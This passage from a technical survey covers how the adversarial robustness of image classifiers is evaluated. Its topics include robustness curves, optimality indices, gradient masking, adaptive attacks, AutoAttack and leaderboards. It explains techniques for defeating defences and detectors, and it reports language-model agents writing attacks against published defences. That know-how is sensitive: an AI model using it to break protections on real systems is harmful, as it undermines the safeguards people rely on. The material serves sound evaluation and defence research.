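| Larger margin plus adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Larger margin in several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four defences at 8/255. KW is third among the defences at 1/255 but leads at both larger budgets. If errors rise in a straight line between the first two budgets, the curves for adversarial training and KW cross just below 2/255. A paper that tested only at 2/255, one of the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, would show a near tie between them.

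Testing at a few more budgets does not, in general, settle which of two classifiers is more robust. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower robust error at every budget in the second.

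The construction needs only one feature. Rule A assigns class 1 to values above −1, and rule B assigns it to values above +1. All class 0 cases lie below −1 and all class 1 cases above +1, so both rules classify every case correctly without an attack. Small changes can make rule A fail only on class 0 cases and rule B only on class 1 cases, because the other cases are more than 2 away from each rule's threshold. The two curves are therefore independent, and the designer can shape each one by choosing how far the relevant cases lie from the threshold. For example, the class 0 cases could be at −1.15, −1.15, −1.35 and −1.35, and the class 1 cases at 1.05, 1.25 and 1.25.

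| Errors out of 7 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rule B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The lead changes at every budget, and adding more cases could extend the pattern indefinitely. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens with trained networks, so finding out requires experiments.

Dong and colleagues found that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate than the standard version on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The larger budget is almost five times the 8/255 used to train both networks, and more than half the smallest distance between differently labelled images. Few users have a reason to care which method is more accurate at that budget. The crossing near 2/255 matters more because it lies within the range that researchers normally test.

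In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked a larger pool of 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten perturbation budgets (ε) using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under L2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places in the ranking as ε changed. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places under L∞.

Rankings can exaggerate the differences between defences, however. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 defences ranked ninth to thirteenth were only 1.6 percentage points apart. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images, so each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A defence in the middle of this pool can move several places with little change in its accuracy relative to the others. The curves show whether a move reflects a real difference.

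### A bend at the training budget

Designers also have to choose a perturbation budget for training, and this choice can show in the curve. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The curves for both datasets change slope at about ε = 0.1, which the researchers consider a possible sign of overfitting to that budget.

The training objective makes such a bend likely. It penalises only errors that an attacker can cause with a change of at most 0.1. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the boundary just far enough from each case, which leaves many cases with an r slightly above 0.1. Robust accuracy then falls slowly up to 0.1 and quickly beyond it. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) also warns that adversarial training can overfit to a specific perturbation size.

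A bend in the curve is not a defect in itself, since the network has learned what its designers trained it to do. But if they also test it at exactly the training budget, they report the point on the curve that makes it look best. An attacker who can exceed that budget by a few per cent may succeed far more often than readers would expect from the reported score.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) measure this with a stability constant in *MultiRobustBench*, a comparison of defences against many kinds of attack. The constant is the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength between a training budget and any test budget close to it. They give the example of a network trained for L2 changes of up to 0.50 and then attacked with a change of 0.51. If its accuracy fell from 60% to 57% over that step, the constant would be 0.03/0.01 = 3; if it fell by only half a point, the constant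 would be 0.5. The tester has to decide which budgets count as close.

### The area under the curve

Curves that cross don't give a ranking, so researchers have looked for a number that describes the whole curve. The obvious candidate is the area under it, which has a simple meaning. In the example with five cases, the case with r = 0.7 adds one fifth to the height of the curve from 0 to 0.7, and so adds 0.7/5 to the area. Summed over all cases, this gives the average distance:

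$$\int_0^{\infty}\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon \;=\; \text{average of } r .$$

In this example, the mean distance is (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 1.1)/5 = 0.48. For attacks without a size limit, Carlini and colleagues consider the mean or median distance the most useful single number. The median, 0.4, is the budget at which robust accuracy drops below one half.

An area of 0.48 is hard to interpret without knowing what other defences achieve. Scionis and colleagues therefore compare each defence with an ideal one assembled from the whole pool. They call the result the Defense Optimality Index, and calculate it separately for each norm:

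1. For every defence and every test case, run several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds.
2. For every case, take the largest of these distances across all defences. Together, these values describe an imaginary defence that is as good on each case as the best real one.
3. Calculate the area under each real defence's curve and under the imaginary defence's curve, which Scionis and colleagues call the defence frontier. Integrate up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.
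4. Divide each real defence's area by the frontier's area.

For two defences and four cases, with distances in L2, the calculation might look like this:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Area (average) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Defence B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 76% |
| Frontier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.525 | 100% |

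On the real CIFAR-10 pool, the highest index was 82% under L2 and 88% under L∞. The ranking sometimes differed sharply from the usual one. A network trained against L1 changes was 14th at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 but third by the index, so it must hold up unusually well against larger changes. Under L∞, one defence had 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, slightly below a rival's 67.9%, but scored higher on the index, with 87.7% to the rival's 83.8%. The order hardly changed when Scionis and colleagues raised the limit on computation from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, which are passes through the network.

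### What an average distance rewards

The index removes the need for a reference ε, but the result still depends on the range of budgets it integrates over. In the example, defence B wins because of one case with a distance of 1.0. If the tester stopped at ε = 0.3, A would have an area of 0.3 and B only 0.175. The lead switches from A to B when the upper limit passes 0.6. Scionis and colleagues integrate until the frontier reaches zero, so every defence gets full credit for its largest distances, even if attacks of that size are unrealistic.

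The score also depends on the pool. If a third defence, C, has distances of 0, 0, 0 and 2.1, adding it raises the frontier's area to 0.8, which lowers A's index from 57% to 38% and B's from 76% to 50%. The order of A and B stays the same because the index divides both areas by the same number, so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by average distance. Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool so that later scores remain comparable, but scores for different norms or datasets still can't be compared.

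Defence C is a bigger problem because it has the highest index of the three, 66%, even though it misclassifies three of the four cases before any attack.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this weakness has affected research. Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The more consistently the copies get the same answer, the larger the certified radius, which is the distance from the input within which that answer provably cannot change. Researchers often rank such classifiers by their average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. This average is therefore also the area under a curve, but the curve plots guaranteed accuracy instead of accuracy under attack.

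Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius if the tester uses enough noisy copies of each input. In their example, two classes are equally common, so this constant classifier is wrong on half of the inputs. A second classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, so its majority answer is always right. With 100 copies per input, the second classifier has an average certified radius of 0.756 and the constant classifier has 0.750. With 200 copies, the constant classifier has the larger radius, 0.913 compared with 0.909.

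Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers that had modified the underlying classifier and claimed the best results so far. Seven based the claim on average certified radius without improving accuracy at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the methods with the best averages did worse on difficult images than simple training with random noise, which also had higher clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues then trained a classifier by discarding difficult images and concentrating on the easy ones. It had the highest average certified radius yet reported on CIFAR-10, which is strong evidence that the average is a poor measure of robustness. They recommend abandoning the average and showing the distribution across images.

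Their experiments concern certified distances, and Scionis and colleagues have no constant rule in their pool. But the same arithmetic applies to the Defense Optimality Index, so a designer who optimised for it could score better by giving up on difficult cases. A table of indices should therefore include clean accuracy.

Another weakness is that the area weights the ε axis evenly, so the stretch from 0.9 to 1.0 counts as much as the one from 0 to 0.1, even if hardly any attacker can make changes that large. A tester who knows the limits attackers face could weight each size by the share of attackers limited to it. Suppose 80% of attackers are limited to changes of 0.2 and the other 20% to changes of 0.8. Defence A then gets 80% of cases right on average, and B only 45%, which reverses their order on the index.

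In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues make the weights explicit. They use 20 strengths for each type of attack, divide a defence's accuracy at each strength by the best accuracy they could achieve there, and average the ratios over a stated distribution of attacks. If the best network gets 4% right at a high strength and another gets 2%, the second has a ratio of 0.5, the same as if it got 40% and the best got 80%. Differences that matter little in practice can therefore change the average a lot.

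Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area under the curve does not show whether a defence does better against small or large changes, and they advise practitioners to consider which sizes of change matter for them. The index is useful for sorting a large pool of defences, but choosing between two requires comparing their curves.

### Planning a sweep

A minimum-norm attack doesn't require choosing budgets in advance, because the distances it finds give the curve at every ε. With a fixed-budget attack, evenly spaced budgets can waste many runs where the curve is almost flat. When Scionis and colleagues reconstructed curves from AutoAttack, they used nine percentiles of the distances they had already found for each network, plus the customary budget. This places the measurements at budgets where inputs begin to fail. To compare several classifiers, a tester should combine the budgets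 chosen for each and run every classifier at all of them. Otherwise, an apparent crossing between their curves may be an artefact of interpolation.

The sweep should also include budgets just below and just above the training budget. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, a reasonable set would be 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 16 and 32, divided by 255, with larger values added until accuracy reaches zero.

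The value at zero is clean accuracy, and leaving it out can make a poor classifier look good. Some papers report attack success only among cases the classifier originally got right. A network that falls from 90% to 45% accuracy under attack then has an attack success rate of 50%, and one that falls from 60% to 36% has a rate of 40%. The second looks safer but is less accurate both with and without an attack. Göpfert and colleagues distinguish the robustness curve from the margin curve, which counts every case where the attacker can change the classifier's answer, correct or not. The margin curve always starts at zero, so it does not measure ordinary errors.

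Measuring at very large budgets mainly tests the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every case, as any attack should once its size is unlimited. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, to which a classifier can give only one answer. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so robust accuracy at that budget cannot exceed 10%, and a higher measured figure means that the attack has failed.

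Measuring full curves takes a lot of computation, which Risse and colleagues list as a limitation of their own method. Scionis and colleagues reduce the computation by testing a new defence with a short attack first. A longer attack can only lower the measured curve, so the test can stop if the new defence's curve is already below that of an established defence after a full-length attack. They could reject one CIFAR-10 defence this way after 4,000 of the planned 12,000 queries. A different kind of attack might still lower the established defence's curve, so the result holds only for the attacks they used.

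One budget is enough if something outside the experiment determines it, such as a physical limit on what the attacker can change or a designer's claim that the classifier withstands changes up to a stated size. One budget is also enough to show that a classifier fails, because robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. A network with 0% accuracy at 2/255 doesn't need testing at 8/255. A single budget can also rank two classifiers whose accuracy curves never cross, but the tester has to measure accuracy at other budgets to know whether they cross.

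## Whether the attack was strong enough

Every point on a robustness curve depends on the attack used to measure it. Because attacks can miss perturbations that cause misclassification, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value for the test cases.

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer for a given case, so the share of cases that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. For neural networks, a common method calculates, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value an allowed perturbation could produce. If the correct class still has the highest score at the least favourable end of the final ranges, the case is safe. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify some cases that no allowed perturbation could change.

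Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of an MNIST network trained for certification. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the network classified 93.96% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack, and certificates guaranteed correct classification for 93.32%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, with only 64 images undecided. The network's original paper had reported 96.38%, which the stronger attacks rule out.

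The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be much wider. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) lists another MNIST network with 92.1% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation budget but only 80.7% certified accuracy. For a defence without certificates, the lower bound is zero, so the robustness estimate depends entirely on the strength of the attack.

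### Gradient masking

The usual attack on a neural network is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, moves the features a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves them back to the nearest allowed point if the step exceeded the budget. It repeats this many times.

PGD needs a gradient that indicates how to change the input to cause an error. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to one of ten levels before processing it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the input unchanged, although a slightly larger change might alter the classifier's answer. In this situation, called gradient masking, harmful perturbations still exist but the attack can't find them.

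Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a large machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network, and none offered certificates. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. There were three causes, each with its own remedy:

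| Why the gradient is useless | How the attack gets round it |
|---|---|
| The classifier contains jumps or numerical errors | Run the real classifier to get its answer, but calculate the gradient from a smooth approximation |
| The classifier makes random choices | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long cleaning procedure makes the gradient vanish or explode | Search only among inputs that the cleaning leaves unchanged |

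One of the broken defences replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers claimed that, combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding made the network less robust because the designers had trained it against an attack that the encoding weakened. There was a clue in their own results, where images crafted against a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack with full access to the defended network did.

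The two defences that didn't mask their gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Athalye and colleagues urged researchers to use adaptive attacks. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, knowing how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. Most papers soon included attacks labelled adaptive.

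The attacks used to test defences were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected 13 published defences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and circumvented every one, although nearly all had already been tested against adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient at any single point is of little use to an attack. The designers ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at every step, which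 reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Another defence added noise to images and used the change in scores to detect crafted ones. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because some stop just across the decision boundary, where a little noise reverses the answer, and others make the network abnormally confident. The defence's paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues searched for perturbations that gave an image the same scores as an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. The detector caught none of the resulting images.

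Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences using only known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein automated what they could. They designed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, with no settings for the tester to adjust. It consists of four attacks and counts a case as a failure if any of them succeeds:

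1. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
2. Targeted Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB is a minimum-norm attack.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

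The second attack is there because cross-entropy, the loss in the first, can mask gradients without any help from the designer. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and two others 8 and 5. These scores correspond to a probability of 0.88 for the correct class. If we multiply all scores by 100, every decision stays the same, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero. The alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another:

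$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{\text{correct class's score} - \text{best other score}}{\text{highest score} - \text{third-highest score}}$$

In the example, this is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, with or without the factor of 100. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, targeted Auto-PGD was usually the strongest on colour photographs and Square Attack on MNIST. The attacks also succeed on different images, so one network's accuracy was 31.2% under the best single attack but 29.4% under all four together.

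In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each part contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, three adversarially trained networks and one network with k-winners-take-all. The table shows the attacks' success rates at a perturbation size of 8/255, and the average number of queries per image, for one of the adversarially trained networks and the k-winners network.

| Attacks run | Adversarially trained | Queries | k-winners-take-all | Queries |
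|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On all three adversarially trained networks, the last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, added almost nothing, yet they more than quadrupled the number of queries. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the first two for ordinary robust networks and all four when a tester suspects gradient masking. But masking is often unintentional, so a tester may not suspect it, and Square Attack is one of the best ways to discover it. Running Square Attack on a sample of the images is a sensible compromise. FAB may also be more useful than it appears from this small study, since it was the strongest of the four on several of the networks from 2020.

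Passing AutoAttack doesn't prove that a defence works. When Croce and Hein tested k-winners-take-all with AutoAttack, its accuracy was 18.5%, far below the 52.4% in the original paper but far above the 0.16% left by the attack designed for that defence.

### Signs of a weak attack

Some results should make a reader doubt the attack, whatever the defence. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One large step succeeds more often than many small ones. The repeated attack has probably become stuck.
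- An attack without access to the network's internals beats one with full access, which could have done everything the weaker attacker did.
- Random changes cause errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger ε hardly raises the success rate.
- Robust accuracy stays above zero at unlimited ε.

One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied showed two of these signs. Its own paper reported that attacks did not reduce accuracy on MNIST to zero even at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image the same grey. When Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random changes per image, accuracy at a budget of 0.3 fell below 50%.

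Using few steps is another reason to doubt that an attack was strong enough, but using many does not guarantee that it was. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often improves little after the first few steps of a 1,000-step run. A defence may also fail even if its evaluation shows no warning signs. Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious ones in the paper on the noise-based detector, but they defeated the detector completely.

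### Comparing the attacks themselves

If results depend so much on the attack, testers need to know which attacks are good. Designers of new attacks usually publish comparisons that favour their own attack, on networks and with computing limits they chose themselves. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under equal conditions on five CIFAR-10 networks, and ran the better implementations on four ImageNet networks as well. Each attack got at most 2,000 queries per image, counting both runs of the network and gradient calculations. The benchmark keeps the best perturbation an attack finds within that limit, even if the attack later moves on to a worse one.

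For each image, the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found serves as the reference. Together, these distances give the curve of an imaginary best attack, much as the Defense Optimality Index assembles an imaginary best defence. Let A be the area under the robustness curve measured with one attack, A* the area under the reference curve, ρ the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. The attack's optimality score is

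$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}} ,$$

with both areas measured up to ε₀. An attack that always matches the reference scores 1, and one that never succeeds scores 0.

Suppose the reference distances for the five test cases are their r values, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, which gives A* = 0.48. Clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 1.1, so ρε₀ is 0.88. If an attack finds distances of 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 for the first four cases and fails on the last, the last counts as 1.1. The attack's area is then (0 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.1)/5 = 0.54, and its score is (0.88 − 0.54)/(0.88 − 0.48) = 85%.

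On CIFAR-10, the best attack in each norm scored between 93% and 98%, averaged over the networks. Targeted Auto-PGD, the second part of AutoAttack, scored highest under L∞, at 97.6%. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, scored 62.9%, and the worst implementation scored 32%. No attack matched the reference everywhere, which supports combining several.

The differences between versions of the same attack were just as large. Auto-PGD under L1 scored 90.9% with its inventors' code and 26% in ART, a widely used software library. The ART version made five random starts by default instead of one and ran out of queries. On ImageNet under L∞, another library's version scored 97%, while the original scored 39.1% because it used a different loss. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. Readers therefore need to know which version of Auto-PGD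 a paper used, not just that it used Auto-PGD.

The scores measure the attacks at their default settings with a fixed number of queries. This limit is fair for comparing attacks, but it would be a mistake to count a defence as robust to perturbations that a longer search would have found. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. The reference distances are also only the smallest that these attacks could find. If all of them miss a smaller perturbation, an attack can score 100% and still overestimate robustness.

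### Programs that design attacks

Researchers have tried to automate more of this work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks with combinations assembled by a program. A more ambitious approach is to have a language model read a defence's paper and code and write an attack against it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) on 51 implementations of published image defences and on 24 that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises. A computer can score the results by running the defence on the altered images.

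The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, reported that the best agent broke 21% of the published implementations. In the final version, a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Progress on the exercises was a poor guide to progress on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the published defences, while the later Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. These models are now well behind the best, so the figures are a minimum for what automated testing can do today. They count against the view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, although a broken implementation does not always refute the defence behind it, since the benchmark sometimes used simplified versions.

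Language-model defences raise the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that fixed collections of attacks, and generic attacks that use little compute, are not enough to test these defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks for each defence.

Automation also requires working code. Carlini and colleagues started from 211 papers with public code but got the defences from only 46 working. The others failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

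### Trees and rule lists

Decision trees and lists of if-then rules have no useful gradient, because a small change to a feature makes no difference until the value crosses a threshold. PGD relies on gradients, so its failure on these models is not evidence that they are robust.

For a single tree, an exact answer is easy to get. Each leaf, or end point, corresponds to a range of values for each feature. The tester checks which leaves the attacker can reach within the budget and whether any of them gives a wrong prediction. A rule list can be rewritten as a tree, so the same check works.

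Most learned tree classifiers add up the scores of many trees, and the worst leaves of different trees may require contradictory changes to the input. Suppose a case has one feature, with value 0.5, an attacker can change it by at most 0.2, and a positive total score is correct.

| Value after the change | Tree A | Tree B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
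| 0.6 to 0.7 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The case is safe because the total never drops below 2. Taking the worst leaf of each tree separately gives a sum of −2, so this shortcut cannot certify the case. The shortcut is fast, and because it never certifies an unsafe case, it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The trees in the example are stumps, meaning that each has only one split. For sums of stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein calculate the exact result under L∞. They group the stumps by feature, check every interval between thresholds as in the table, and add up the worst totals for the features. This works because under L∞ changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change another. The method also works for a hand-written scorecard that awards points for each feature separately.

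Deeper trees mix features, which makes the exact problem very hard. Testers can use an integer programming solver for it. They represent each threshold question and each leaf by a variable that is 0 or 1, and add constraints so that every tree ends in one leaf and all answers about a feature fit a single value. The solver looks for an allowed combination that produces a wrong decision. For Andriushchenko and Hein's trees on all ten MNIST digits, the solver took five and a half days, compared with 4.6 seconds for the fast bound.

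The remaining option is an attack that only queries the classifier. Andriushchenko and Hein's version changes features at random and keeps a change if it lowers the correct class's score. Some classifiers return only a decision, such as "approve" or "reject", without a score. Attacks exist for these too, and Tramèr and colleagues note that they can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

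A comparison goes wrong when the tester gets an exact result for one classifier and only attacks the other. Andriushchenko and Hein trained sums of stumps and of deeper trees to distinguish the digits 1 and 5, without any defence. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was as follows:

| | Query-only attack | Exact | Fast lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper trees | 40.9% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Stumps | – | 14.6% | 14.6% |

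The stumps' robustness is easy to calculate exactly. A tester who did that but only attacked the trees would find the trees almost three times as robust, even though the stumps are actually more robust. The error always favours the classifier tested with the weaker search. Hand-written rules are often simple enough to test exactly, so they will tend to be at a disadvantage in a comparison with a complex learned classifier.

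Using the same attack on both classifiers doesn't remove the bias, because the attack can miss more of the manipulations that would fool one classifier than the other. On trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained to be robust, the query-only attack and the exact calculation both gave 98.7%, but on ordinary trees they differed by more than 30 percentage points.

If exact results are out of reach for one of the classifiers, the tester can still compare ranges. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees for all ten digits have an exact robust accuracy of 87.5%. One neural network in their comparison lies between 91.9% (certified) and 93.9% (under attack), so it is more robust than the trees even if a stronger attack would lower the second figure. The network with 80.7% certified and 92.1% under attack could be more or less robust than the trees, and its rank would depend on which figure the tester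 used.

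## Public leaderboards and what must be held equal

Designers of defences choose their own attacks, budgets and test images, which makes their scores hard to compare. A public leaderboard fixes these choices for every defence. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most widely used leaderboard for image classifiers.

RobustBench ranks networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for the first two and 4/255 for ImageNet, and a separate CIFAR-10 ranking uses an L2 budget of 0.5. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network, so designers can't raise their scores by choosing a weak attack. To enter, designers must publish a paper and hand over the trained network. An entry without the network can appear only temporarily, labelled "unverified".

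Anyone who finds a stronger attack can submit the result, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy so far in a separate column. The k-winners-take-all defence shows why this is necessary. It kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had lowered the figure by more than 10 percentage points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. An attack designed for this defence left only 0.16%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points.

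### Defences that may not enter

Three kinds of classifier are excluded because AutoAttack can fail on them even when harmful perturbations exist.

| Excluded | Why the standard attack is unreliable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with zero gradients | Gradient attacks get no direction, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker | Rounding the pixel values |
| Classifiers that make random choices | The gradient varies from run to run, and so may the answer for the same image | Altering each image at random before classifying it |
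| Classifiers that run an optimisation for every input | Following the gradient through the whole optimisation is very difficult or expensive | Using an image generator to search for a clean version of the input |

A more recent case supports the rule against randomness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence that randomly preprocesses each image. A plot of its loss surface was full of spikes, where gradient attacks get stuck. Switching off the randomness made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum, so randomness was not the only obstacle to these attacks.

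Designers of defences excluded from a leaderboard have to devise their own tests. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a module to adversarially trained networks that makes their output change abruptly after tiny changes to the image. Because AutoAttack alone would overestimate such a network's robustness, Wang also crafts perturbations on several substitute networks, including the original one without the module.

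The rules also exclude classifiers that testers can assess reliably in other ways, such as randomised smoothing, which comes with certificates, and decision trees or lists of hand-written rules, which allow an exact calculation. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they considered reliable scores more important than admitting every defence. They plan to relax the rules when reliable standard tests become available.

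### The current leaders

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard in July 2026. One method, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), held first place in all four rankings. It modifies a network after training, so the last column gives the robust accuracy of the same network without that modification.

| Ranking | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Without MeanSparse |
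|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 59.6% |

Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017, against weaker attacks than AutoAttack. By 2023 the record was 70.7%, set by Wang, Pang and colleagues in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

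The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, and the best published ImageNet results are no longer on it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% with a method called AdvXL, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.5%. Both used AutoAttack.

### Data, network size and compute

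The AdvXL network has a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on more than a billion images. Earlier adversarially trained networks for ImageNet had at most about 200 million parameters, and 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries on the leaderboard used no extra training data. AdvXL's 11.4-point lead over the previous record therefore doesn't show that its training method is better.

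Bartoldson and colleagues measured these influences on CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, which other programs had generated to resemble CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network reduces only the first term and more images reduce only the second, so increasing one without the other eventually stops helping. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. It depends on how realistic the images are, and is about 0.56 for one of the better generators and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. Two entries that both used synthetic data may therefore have benefited from it by very different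 amounts.

The formula suggested that the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. Using about the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%, 0.9 points above the old record. With a larger network, 500 million training images and much more compute, they reached 73.7%. By comparison, another group's change to the architecture had raised the record from 70.7% to 71.1%. If an entry combines a new idea with ten times the compute, its lead could easily come from the compute.

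Robust accuracy also depends on how designers use the training compute. In the AdvXL experiments, Wang and colleagues tried two ways of cutting the compute for the first stage of training to a quarter. Shrinking the images lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, and hiding random parts of them lowered it to 46.5%. These figures come from 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

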